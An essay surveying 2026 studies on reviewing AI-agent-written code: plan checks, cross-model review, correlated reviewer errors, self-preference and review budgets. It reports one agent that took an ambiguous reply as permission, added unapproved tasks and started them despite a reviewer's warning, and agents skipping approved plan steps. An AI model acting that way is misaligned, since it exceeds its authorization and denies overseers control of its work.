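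The V-Model, an older engineering scheme, also gives each level of work its own check. Acceptance tests check requirements, system tests check the system's design, integration tests check the architecture, and unit tests check individual modules. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) tried to measure whether pull requests contain evidence of these checks. Their tool agreed with human labels 4 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the level, which was below the 80 percent they had required. The two human raters also agreed only weakly with each other. The V-Model is still a useful checklist, but the study doesn't reliably show how often teams follow it.

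### The claim that late defects cost far more

Many engineers justify early checks with the rule that a defect costs far more to fix the later someone finds it. Charts of the effect show costs rising 40-fold or 100-fold before release. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation of the rule to Boehm. He reported the effect in 1976 and charted it in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, using data on large systems from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, but nobody published the individual data points. A 2004 report on NASA projects lists nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's book rests on real project data, and several of the others use invented examples.

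Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. All the teams used the Team Software Process, in which developers log their time in minutes and inspect their work at every stage. The table shows the median number of minutes it took to find and fix a defect, grouped by when the defect arose and when the team removed it.

| Defect arose in | First check | Integration test | System test |
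|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation, before development | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 14 | 13 |

The largest increase in the table is about 2.5-fold, for requirements defects that lasted until integration testing, but times varied so much that even this could be due to chance. Only one increase was statistically significant in the study, a threefold rise for planning defects found in unit testing. These results are far below a 40-fold rise but are consistent with a twofold or threefold one.

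The study has no data from after release, when the rule predicts the highest costs. The Team Software Process may also have suppressed the effect, since teams using it removed 44 percent of defects before coding began. Two of the study's coauthors worked for the institute that developed the process. Menzies and colleagues conclude that the effect isn't a general law, but they accept that it may persist in safety-critical or architecturally complex systems and in poorly disciplined projects.

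Agents weaken the case for early review. The blog post *socialize the plan* (2026) observes that objections to a design used to waste the work of whoever had written the code, whereas a team can now update the plan and rerun the agent. If an agent can replace the discount rule in five minutes, throwing away the old code wastes almost no work.

The shop's reviewer, however, has already spent 48 minutes on the wrong version and now has to read another. A mistake does more harm after merge, as other changes come to depend on it, and more again after release. An agent can close the gift-card hole but can't recover the lost money. When a defect in agent-written code is found late, the harm probably depends less on how much code the agent must rewrite than on how much people have read, built on or lost in the meantime.

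### The move toward specifications and layered checks

Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, describe teams that have moved much of their effort to the start. The two researchers interviewed five practitioners, chosen from 50 respondents to a survey of one Swiss university's computer science alumni. Stolze analyzed the interviews alone, using ChatGPT to help translate and summarize, and four of the five interviewees later discussed the preliminary findings.

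One participant, a software architect and chief technology officer, estimated that reviewing an AI-written implementation by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. If the agent takes ten minutes, the review takes 30 to 40. If a faster model wrote the same code in five minutes, the ratio would double but the reviewer's work would be the same, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much harder review has become. The participant also estimated that two-thirds of the time now goes into refining the specification, because a model will implement a weak specification that an experienced engineer would question.

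Stolze and Strässle describe three layers of checks. Specifications and instruction files guide the agent before it writes anything. Tests and automated style and architecture rules then check its output. People handle questions that neither layer can settle, such as architectural trade-offs. Teams can move a check from one layer to another. One participant, who later became a coauthor, wants an automated rule for every convention that matters, so that reviewers don't have to keep repeating it.

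Another participant said that on one project, AI-written changes piled up for months without enough review, and the team eventually had to rebuild a substantial feature from scratch. The participant thought that without AI the team would have written less code and might have noticed the problem earlier. Because AI made code quick to produce, the team had more to redo when it found the problem late.

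Five interviews can show that such practices exist, but not how common or effective they are. In the survey, only 13 of the 50 respondents used instruction files for agents, and six followed a structured sequence from requirements to design to tasks. Respondents to the much larger *Level Up!* survey also favored upstream measures, and O'Reilly's *beyond code review* argues for moving effort from review to specification and testing. None of these sources includes measurements of whether the shift reduces escaped defects.

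AI reviewers can check specifications too. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026), an AI reviewer compared each document with a fixed list of possible defects before a person approved it. In the four projects with surviving reports, its first review found a blocking problem in every specification and in three of the four plans. The most common problems in specifications were technical claims without a source and acceptance criteria that depended on opinion. The most common problem in plans was steps with no way to verify them.

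Some of these findings were probably false alarms. The reviewer was instructed to expect no defects most of the time, yet only five of its 111 reports were clean. Abdo and Brom ran all the projects themselves and had no independent record of the real defects, so they couldn't calculate a miss rate or a false alarm rate.

### When checking a plan pays

Suppose a plan check takes a person 10 minutes and catches 60 percent of wrong plans. Each wrong plan that gets through wastes 90 minutes later, mostly on reviewing code that the team then throws away. If w is the share of plans that are wrong, the check saves time on average when

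w × 0.6 × 90 > 10

which means when more than about 18.5 percent of plans are wrong. If only 10 percent are wrong, the team spends 100 minutes on checks for every wrong plan and saves 54.

The threshold of 18.5 percent is sensitive to the other numbers. It rises to 37 percent if better agents and tools halve the later waste to 45 minutes. It rises to about 21 percent if the person also sends back a tenth of the sound plans, losing 15 minutes on each. It falls to about 9 percent if reading the plan shortens every later code review by five minutes. For plans that could waste 50 hours when wrong, as one that overlooks gift cards might, it is about half a percent. A team can therefore have good reason to check every plan that touches payments and none of the plans for small fixes.

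Few teams know how many of their plans are wrong. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a deployed coding system whose engineers approved 82 percent of its plans. If the other 18 percent were all wrong, and engineers caught 60 percent of wrong plans, then 30 percent of all plans were wrong, well above the threshold. But engineers may also reject a workable plan because they prefer another design. A team could get a better estimate by counting how many finished changes it sends back in a month because the plan was wrong.

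### What happens after approval

Felder and colleagues tested a more careful kind of plan review with 16 developers. Each developer planned one feature of a bookmark manager in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, and another in Waypoint, which sets out a plan's assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria and lets the developer comment on each. Review took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 without it, including the agent's time for revisions. If the developer were occupied for all 18 minutes, the check in the example would save time only if more than a fifth of plans were wrong, even if it caught every wrong plan.

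The developers used the time for more substantial requests. With Waypoint, they asked for tests or other evidence 20 times and corrected the required behavior 15 times, compared with six and seven times without it. Agents then implemented all 32 plans without human help. Of the requests that Felder and colleagues could trace into the work, the agents followed 31 of 33 from the Waypoint plans but only 11 of 18 from the ordinary plans. Better plan review may not explain the difference, because Waypoint also instructs the agent to check each criterion and record the evidence as it implements the plan.

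All 32 implementations passed every test for the requested features, and so did 16 that agents wrote without a plan. The study therefore can't show that approving a plan prevents defects. The tests also missed a lot. One agent working from an ordinary plan passed even though it stopped after the server code, without making the planned web and mobile changes.

That agent didn't carry out its approved plan, which is one of the main arguments against relying on early review. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix software issues, most of them with instructions to follow a set plan. The standard plan was to find the bug, reproduce it, fix it and check the fix. Agents often skipped stages or changed their order. Reminding them of the plan every five steps reduced these departures and improved the results. Agents did worse with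 a poor plan than with no plan. That is a reason to check plans, although the plans in the study were general workflows rather than designs for a particular change.

An agent can also misread an approval. In one of Abdo and Brom's projects, the agent took an ambiguous reply as permission to replace a book's figures and added four tasks to an approved list. The AI reviewer warned that nobody had approved the new tasks. The agent edited them and started work within two minutes, without asking anyone. Abdo and Brom later had the work reversed.

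People may also approve plans as carelessly as they approve code. Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners. Six described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or passing them through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". A better plan format may not fix this. In the experiment, developers were more willing to let the agent proceed with a Waypoint plan, but they did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan.

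Early approval does the most damage when it replaces later review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, describes one who barely read finished code because "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before". It also found similar shortcuts, such as treating test results as guarantees of correct code. In the shop example, a person who approves a plan that specifies "more than $100" and then skips the code will miss the mistake if the code uses "at least 100".

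### Checking while the agent works

Checking intermediate steps can stop an agent before it builds on a mistake, but a person who runs several agents can't watch them all. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) had a small model score each action that a coding agent proposed. If the score was low, the agent generated alternatives and the small model chose among them. When the agent used MiniMax-M2.7, it generated alternatives at only 3.4 percent of steps. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved rose from 75.5 to 77.2 percent, and the cost rose by 9 percent. When the agent's own model compared alternatives at every step, the share was 75.3 percent, at more than three times the original cost.

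The 1.7-point gain is only a little larger than the 1.4-point spread between runs without any checking, and the cost figures exclude the cost of the small model. The evidence that checking every step is wasteful is stronger than the evidence that selective checking improves the code.

Some errors are visible only during the work. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examines agents that write the right code and then lose it. In five cases, an intermediate edit matched the official fix exactly. A checkpoint that saved edits once they passed the benchmark's official tests would have recovered all five, but an agent building a new feature at work doesn't have those tests.

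*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of organizing checks, using seven coding models. The table gives the range of average changes in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points. In Terminal-Bench, an agent carries out tasks through a command line.

| When checking happens | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions before the agent starts | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
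| Reminders while it works | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| A self-check when it tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Independent review before acceptance | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

Independent review of finished work gave the most consistent gains and raised costs by at most 25 percent. Self-checks that rejected the agent's finished work and told it to continue raised costs by 48 to 76 percent. When Zhang and colleagues ran two of the self-checks earlier, leaving the agent time for repairs, average scores were 0.7 to 4.4 points higher across the two benchmarks. The advantage of independent review is harder to attribute to timing, because a different model did the checking.

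## Which model should review

A team that uses AI to review agent-written code can choose among several reviewers. The agent can check its own work before the session ends. The same model can review the change in a fresh session, without the conversation in which it wrote the code. Or a different model can review it, either weaker than the author, about as strong, or stronger.

Suppose the agent has misread the request and applied the shop's discount to orders of exactly $100. If it reviews its code in the same session, it will probably treat that reading as settled. In a fresh session it has to read the request again, but it may well make the same mistake. A different model may read the request differently. A stronger model is more likely to test an order of exactly $100, whoever wrote the code.

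Cross-model review can help because the reviewer has different blind spots from the model that wrote the code, or simply because it is better at reviewing. A team should pay for models from two AI developers if the different blind spots help, but if the benefit comes from reviewing ability, it should use its best reviewer for all code, including code that the same model wrote.

### How often two reviewers miss the same defect

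If two reviewers have miss rates m1 and m2, the share of defects that both miss is

m1m2 + r√(m1(1 − m1)m2(1 − m2))

where r is the correlation between their misses. To see why, score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The share that both miss is the average of the product of the two scores, which equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is r times the two standard deviations, and a score that is 1 a share m of the time has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)).

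If each reviewer misses half of the defects, together they miss 25 percent when r = 0, 37.5 percent when r = 0.5, and 50 percent when r = 1, where the second review finds no additional defects.

A team can lower the joint miss rate by choosing a second reviewer whose misses are less correlated with the first's, or one that misses fewer defects. If the joint rate starts at 37.5 percent, reducing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers it to 30 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.5 but reducing the second reviewer's miss rate from 50 to 36 percent also lowers it to 30 percent. A team can't tell from the joint rate alone which change occurred.

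Misses can also be correlated without any shared training, because some defects are harder for everyone to find. Suppose half of the defects are obvious and each of two reviewers misses 10 percent of them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer misses 90 percent. Even if the misses are independent within each group, 41 percent of all defects get past both reviewers, which corresponds to r = 0.64. Typing 0.09 for 0.9 is an obvious defect. The gift-card hole is probably a subtle one, and switching to another developer's model won't make it easier to see.

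### Independent programmers who made the same mistakes

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and taking the majority answer. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more.

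Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, there would have been only about 126 such tests, given the programs' individual failure rates.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They limited their conclusion to this one small program. Supporters of N-version programming still criticized the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms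 of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Failures overlapped even across agents and languages, often where the specification was hard or ambiguous.

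Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68 percent of the possible groups never failed. A second opinion can therefore be worth having even if its errors overlap with those of the first. Reviewers' errors may overlap more than these programs' errors did, though, because a reviewer starts by reading somebody else's solution and can pick up its assumptions.

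### Shared errors across language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while picking wrong answers at random would give 33 percent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

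Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by two to seven percentage points after the researchers controlled for other features such as accuracy. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. So choosing a reviewer from another developer probably removes only a small part of the overlap in mistakes, and two leading models may share more mistakes than two mediocre ones.

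These percentages can't be used as r in the formula because they describe which wrong answer two models choose when both err, not how often both err. But they suggest how a false acceptance can happen. When one model marked another's answers, it accepted a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. As a result, judges overrated weaker models, especially those from their own developer. They also marked down stronger models for correct answers to questions the judges would have got wrong.

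The same limit applies to adding more models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their combined votes carried about as much information as two independent votes, and the panel did not perform meaningfully better than its best member. A common formula for the number of effective votes is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between them. Nine judges amount to 2.2 votes when r is about 0.39, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would amount to no more than 2.6. Code gives reviewers more to investigate than a pair of sentences does, so the limit for code review may be higher.

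### A fresh session compared with a different model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared the options on 30 artifacts generated by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions, with Claude and three models from other developers as reviewers. The table shows the conditions in which the reviewer received only the artifact, without the original request. In the same-session reviews, the request was still visible in the conversation.

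| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude, same session, second round | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% |

Moving Claude to a fresh session did not significantly change its F1 score. GPT-5.4 found the most errors, but its F1 score was not significantly higher than Claude's in the fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three outside models, found fewer errors than Claude did when checking its own work, so using a different model is evidently not enough if that model is a weak reviewer.

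Only the second round in the same session did significantly worse than a fresh session. This may be partly because the instructions told the reviewer to concentrate on parts it hadn't already criticized. If it followed them, it would leave out errors it had already listed. In the first run, the two rounds together found 53 errors, so the second round was a poor review by itself but probably of some use.

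In the main result, one fresh-session review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7 percent), while two fresh-session reviews found 64 (42.7 percent). That difference is statistically significant. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 artifacts with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76.

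Much of the mixed pair's gain over two fresh-session reviews comes from its second reviewer finding more errors. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors, 29 of them new, while the second fresh-session review found at most 37, eight of them new. Based on these counts, the correlation between misses was about 0.31 for Claude and GPT-5.4, and between 0.36 and 0.49 for the two Claude reviews, depending on which runs are paired. If the second Claude review had found 64 errors with the same correlation, the pair's total would be 52 to 56 percent according to the formula. So at least 10 of the 14 percentage points could come from the second reviewer finding more errors, and the rest from it finding different ones.

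Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total from 85 errors to 87.

Changing the reviewer's instructions is a simpler way to get different findings than changing the model. Song had three models audit two software libraries for security, each in turn as an attacker, a defender and an architect. Reviews by one model in two roles shared 23 percent of their findings on average, compared with 15 percent for reviews by two models in the same role. Nobody checked whether the findings were real, so the extra ones may include many false alarms.

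### Code and documents

The fresh-session reviewer did best on code and worst on prose. Its F1 score on code was 40.7 percent, compared with 29.8 for GPT-5.4 with the same instructions and 37.2 when GPT-5.4 also saw the original request. On the tutorials, the six cross-model conditions scored 30.1 to 42.1 percent, and the four same-model conditions scored 17.4 to 24.5.

Song suggests that the model which wrote the code understands its structure better, while an outside model brings different expectations to a document. That explanation is a guess, and the code results come from only ten artifacts with 50 errors. The fresh session led on code because it raised fewer false alarms. It found 36.7 percent of the planted errors, while GPT-5.4 with the request found 40.0 percent, so a team that cares most about missed errors might still choose GPT-5.4.

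In about 7 percent of their false alarms, outside reviewers flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent, perhaps because it wasn't in their training data. A team that relies on a new library should expect some of these.

### Problems with the data

Song audited the records and found that the 360 same-model sessions have no raw output, because the Claude session that ran them transcribed their findings. Song also found that 92 percent of the findings in one run appeared word for word in the script that created the files, and excluded that run and 14 failed cross-model sessions.

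An automatic matcher decided whether each finding matched a planted error. It could give credit for naming the right line even if the reviewer described a different problem. It compared keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have missed some of their correct findings. GPT-5.4 could read files in its working directory, and nobody recorded which one. Song found no sign that GPT-5.4 had read the answers but can't rule it out. The language mismatch and any access to the answers would both favor GPT-5.4 over the fresh-session reviewer.

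The results also varied widely, with three runs of fresh-session review finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the best run. When Song applied the comparison to public data from 2024 on mistakes by older models, a mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more than two same-model reviews, which could be chance. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a strong outside reviewer finds errors a second fresh session would miss, but weak evidence that the gain comes from using a different model.

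### A reviewer that rewrites the code

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (run in OpenAI's Codex) in every pairing of writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft but couldn't run the code. It then submitted either the original program or a corrected version, which the researchers checked against hidden tests.

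| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Claude's review improved Codex's drafts, but Codex's review made Claude's drafts worse. Xiang and colleagues therefore recommend having Claude review Codex's work and not the other way around. On these problems, Claude alone did at least as well as any pair.

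Each model in the study reviewed both its own programs and the other model's, so we can roughly separate the effect of using a different reviewer from the effect of using a more capable one. After cross-model review, 200 of 232 programs passed, compared with 204 after same-model review, so using a different model was no better on average. But 210 passed when Claude reviewed and 194 when Codex did. Which model reviewed therefore mattered more than whether it had also written the program. The study covers only one pair of models, and one of them was clearly stronger at the task.

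The damage to Claude's drafts depends partly on how few of them needed fixing. If a share p of drafts already work, and the reviewer breaks a share b of those and fixes a share f of the rest, review raises the pass rate only if

f(1 − p) > bp

Claude's drafts included 106 that worked and 10 that didn't. Codex's rewrites broke 13 of the working ones, so even if it had fixed all 10 failures, three fewer programs would have passed than before the review. A reviewer that rewrites code has to be more careful with working programs when the author is better, because there are fewer failures to fix and more working programs to break.

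In one case, Codex replaced a working sorted-list solution with one that used a different data structure and failed. Kim and colleagues' findings suggest one cause. Codex failed 28 percent of the problems when working alone, and on some of those it may have rejected Claude's correct approach in favor of its own wrong one.

A reviewer that only comments can't break code this way. If it wrongly objects to the shop's discount rule, the rule still works and somebody spends a few minutes dismissing the comment, whereas a reviewer that rewrites the code would introduce a defect. Comments lose this advantage if an agent applies them all automatically. But a comment fixes nothing until someone acts on it, so a team that only wants comments still needs an author who will respond to them.

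Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether the code needs changing. A team can also run its tests on both versions and keep the original unless it fails a test that the new version passes. This test rule would prevent many needless rewrites, but it would also discard fixes for defects that no test covers.

### Newer models and their own code

Both developers have released stronger models since that study. The newest large test, in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each of ten models reviewed code by all ten, including its own, without knowing which model had written it. The test had 109 pairs of implementations for each author model, and each pair contained one correct and one wrong implementation of the same request. The reviewers could write and run tests. Here are the results for six of the models.

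| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% |

GPT-6 Astra missed the least wrong code, but it rejected 60 percent of the wrong code and 58 percent of the correct code, so it hardly told them apart. Opus 5.5 was the best of the ten at telling them apart, yet it accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong code, far more than the 47 percent of wrong Django patches it accepted at medium effort. This may be partly because some of the wrong implementations broke features from earlier requests that the current request didn't mention.

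Several models accepted wrong code more often when they had written it themselves. Opus 5.5 accepted 91 percent of its own wrong implementations and 75 percent of other models'. Three GPT models accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own and 37 to 52 percent of other models'. Four of the ten reviewers showed no clear difference.

The GPT models also rejected less of their own correct code (14 to 34 percent) than of other models' correct code (45 to 61 percent), which weakens the case for cross-model review. Suppose a GPT model reviews 1,000 changes, of which 100 are wrong. If another model wrote them, it catches about 33 more of the wrong ones than if it had written them itself, but it also rejects about 260 more of the correct ones, or roughly eight extra false alarms for each extra defect caught. Most of the difference is strictness, and a team could get much the same effect by telling any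 reviewer to be stricter.

### Whether models prefer their own work

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. Many studies have reported it, but *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early ones did not separate it from real differences in quality. A strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. The pairs in the BOBA test avoid this problem because hidden tests had already established which code was wrong.

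Models may also prefer their own code because of its style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models chose between two solutions to the same short programming problem. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75 percent of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's solutions to the same problems 63 and 64 percent of the time. When only one solution had a docstring, a short description at the top of a function, Claude chose that solution 84 percent of the time. After the researchers removed such surface differences from the code, no significant self-preference remained.

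The BOBA test removed identifying information from the project history, but that wouldn't hide a model's style. The reviewers may have responded to style, or they may have made the same assumptions about the request as the model that wrote the code. The second possibility would also explain why strict reviewers rejected so much correct code from other models, since correct code can still differ from what the reviewer would have written. An automatic formatter could remove style differences before review, but not shared assumptions.

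### Capability, strictness and the rule for blocking

A reviewer's results also depend on which of its findings count as a rejection. Dong compared the GPT-5.6 reviewer described earlier with a stronger Claude model on short functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Each reviewer read every function eight times.

| What counts as a rejection | GPT-5.6: defective | GPT-5.6: correct | Claude: defective | Claude: correct |
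|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finding serious enough to block the change | 30.0% | 16.0% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Any finding | 34.5% | 19.3% | 59.1% | 34.0% |

Under the first rule, the outside model seems much better. Under the second, the Claude model flagged far more of the defective functions but also raised more false alarms. It had apparently identified problems that it didn't classify as blocking. The comparison is imperfect because the Claude model's eight readings were nearly identical and the analysis using the second rule was exploratory.

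On scientific code, the GPT-5.6 reviewer had a clearer advantage over Haiku reviewing its own work. When instructed to judge a single step, GPT-5.6 flagged 73 percent of the defective programs and 36 percent of the correct ones, while Haiku flagged 26 and 18 percent respectively. Haiku is a small model, so the advantage could come from GPT-5.6 being more capable or from its being a different model.

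Reviewers can differ mainly in how often they raise false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* cites a test of twelve models on pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5 percent of the faulty designs, but they rejected from 2 to 59 percent of the correct ones. Since almost any of these models would catch the defects on similar work, the sensible choice is the one that rejects the least correct work.

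### Choosing a second reviewer

The model that reviews best alone may not be the best one to add to a team's current reviewer. Suppose a team collects 100 changes that it knows to be wrong, and its current reviewer misses 50 of them. Candidate A misses 45, including 35 that the current reviewer also misses. Candidate B misses 55, including only 30 that the current reviewer also misses. Candidate A is better if the team wants only one reviewer, but Candidate B is the better second reviewer because 30 wrong changes would get past both reviewers, compared with 35 if the team added Candidate A.

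The team should run the same test on correct changes, because false alarms add up across models as they do across repeated readings. Dong combined 20 readings from three model families, which together flagged 48 percent of the defective functions and 36 percent of the correct ones.

The sample also has to contain enough different changes. In the example, a gap of five defects could easily be chance, and running each reviewer ten times on the same 100 changes wouldn't add new defects to the sample. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, corrected for this problem in a study of review with several models. Two passes had found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs, and one pass in 14 of 24. The difference looked significant (p = 0.017), but the 24 runs were three repetitions of eight cases. Treating each case as one observation raised the p-value to 0.0625. Kwon estimates that settling the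 question would take 12 to 25 cases, rather than more repetitions of the same eight.

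## Dividing a limited review budget

Once a team knows roughly what each kind of review costs and catches, it has to decide which changes get which kind. For every change it chooses a depth, a time and a reviewer, or decides to skip review. The best set of choices makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ pᵢ × Lᵢ × mᵢ

Here pᵢ is the chance that change i is defective, Lᵢ is the harm the defect would do if missed, and mᵢ is the chance that the chosen checks miss it. The checks must also fit within the team's limits on people's time, money and delay, and time spent on false alarms counts toward those limits.

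Bhati argues that review should adapt to risk instead of being uniformly manual or automated. Risk here means the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause. A help page with a 30 percent chance of a typo that costs $10 has a risk of $3. A payment change with a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 loss has a risk of $1,000, although it is far less likely to be wrong.

### What the last hour of review should achieve

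Imagine that the online shop's reviewer spent her last hour on payment code preventing $300 of expected harm, and her last hour on product pages preventing $20. Moving one hour from product pages to payments would have prevented about $280 more. The next move gains less, because extra reading of the same code finds fewer and fewer new defects. Moving hours stops paying when the last hour prevents the same expected harm in both places. If h is the time spent on a change, the condition is

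−pᵢ × Lᵢ × (dmᵢ/dh) = λ

with the same λ for every change that gets any review. A change gets none if even its first minutes would prevent less harm per hour than λ.

λ is also the value of one more hour of review. If it is $150 and a reviewer costs $100 an hour, the shop should buy more review time. If it is $30, the reviewer has better things to do. Money and delay have prices of the same kind.

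Under the rule, some changes get more review time than others, and some remain riskier than others. Reading rarely reveals certain defects, such as errors that depend on the timing of events. For code where such defects are the main concern, a slow staged release may be a better use of the budget than another hour of reading, however dangerous the change is.

### One hundred changes and twenty reviews

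Ten of a team's next 100 changes each have a 20 percent chance of a defect that would cause a loss of 100. The other 90 each have a 10 percent chance of a defect that would cause a loss of 5. Without review, the expected loss is 10 × 0.2 × 100 + 90 × 0.1 × 5, or 245. People can review 20 of these changes and catch 60 percent of the defects in them.

| Use of the 20 human reviews | People only | With an AI reviewer that catches half of all defects independently |
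|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 122.5 |
| 20 changes chosen at random | 215.6 | 107.8 |
| Five risky changes and 15 ordinary ones | 180.5 | 90.3 |
| All ten risky changes and ten ordinary ones | 122 | 61 |
| All ten risky changes, twice each | 77 | 38.5 |

Which changes get reviewed matters more here than how well reviewers read them. Perfect reviewers who picked 20 changes at random would leave an expected loss of 196, compared with 180.5 for ordinary reviewers who recognize only half of the risky changes.

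The fourth row still wastes effort on ordinary changes, where each review prevents only 0.3 of expected loss. A risky change that has already had one review still carries an expected loss of 8. The last row assumes that a second reviewer catches 60 percent of the remaining defects, which is optimistic, but catching just 4 percent would prevent more loss than reviewing an ordinary change.

The AI column also depends on the optimistic assumption that the AI reviewer and people miss defects independently. If the AI reviewer catches only defects that people would catch anyway, it adds nothing on the 20 changes they read, and the loss in the fourth row falls from 122 to 102 instead of to 61. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, the loss falls to about 86. On the 80 changes that nobody reads, the AI reviewer prevents the same harm whatever the correlation. Even without human reviewers,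 it does about as well as people who recognize every risky change.

Real teams don't know these probabilities and losses, but they may not need precise values. A risky change in the example carries 40 times the expected loss of an ordinary one, so the team would still rank them correctly if its estimate of that ratio were off by a factor of ten. Recognizing a risky change that looks ordinary is harder.

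### Passing doubtful cases upward

In a cascade, a cheap reviewer decides the clear cases and sends doubtful ones to a more expensive reviewer. Suppose an AI reviewer handles 1,000 changes, of which 100 are wrong. It rejects 50 of the wrong ones, marks 20 as doubtful and confidently approves 30. It also marks 90 correct changes as doubtful. People then read 110 changes instead of 1,000 and catch 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so 38 wrong changes get through.

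Better human reviewers could reduce that to 30 but no further, because they never see the changes that the AI reviewer confidently passed. The team could escalate more changes by requiring more confidence for a pass, but this works only if the AI reviewer is less confident when it is wrong. If it misreads "over $100" as including $100, it can confidently pass a discount rule that makes the same mistake. In the Django study, escalating every accepted patch for which the reviewer had named a specific functional concern would have sent only 56 percent of the false acceptances to a person.

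Researchers have tried to make the decision to escalate more reliable. *Trust or Escalate* estimates an AI judge's confidence and accepts its verdict only when that confidence is high enough to guarantee a chosen rate of agreement with people. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds for code, because people also miss many defects. *Trace-Aware Routing for Cost-Effective Human–AI Collaborative Labeling*, which is about judging AI-generated images, tries to send people only the labels that are probably wrong, within a fixed budget. It warns that AI labelers can make systematic errors on subtle cases, and those are the cases where a reviewer is most likely to be confidently wrong.

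### Screening changes before people approve them

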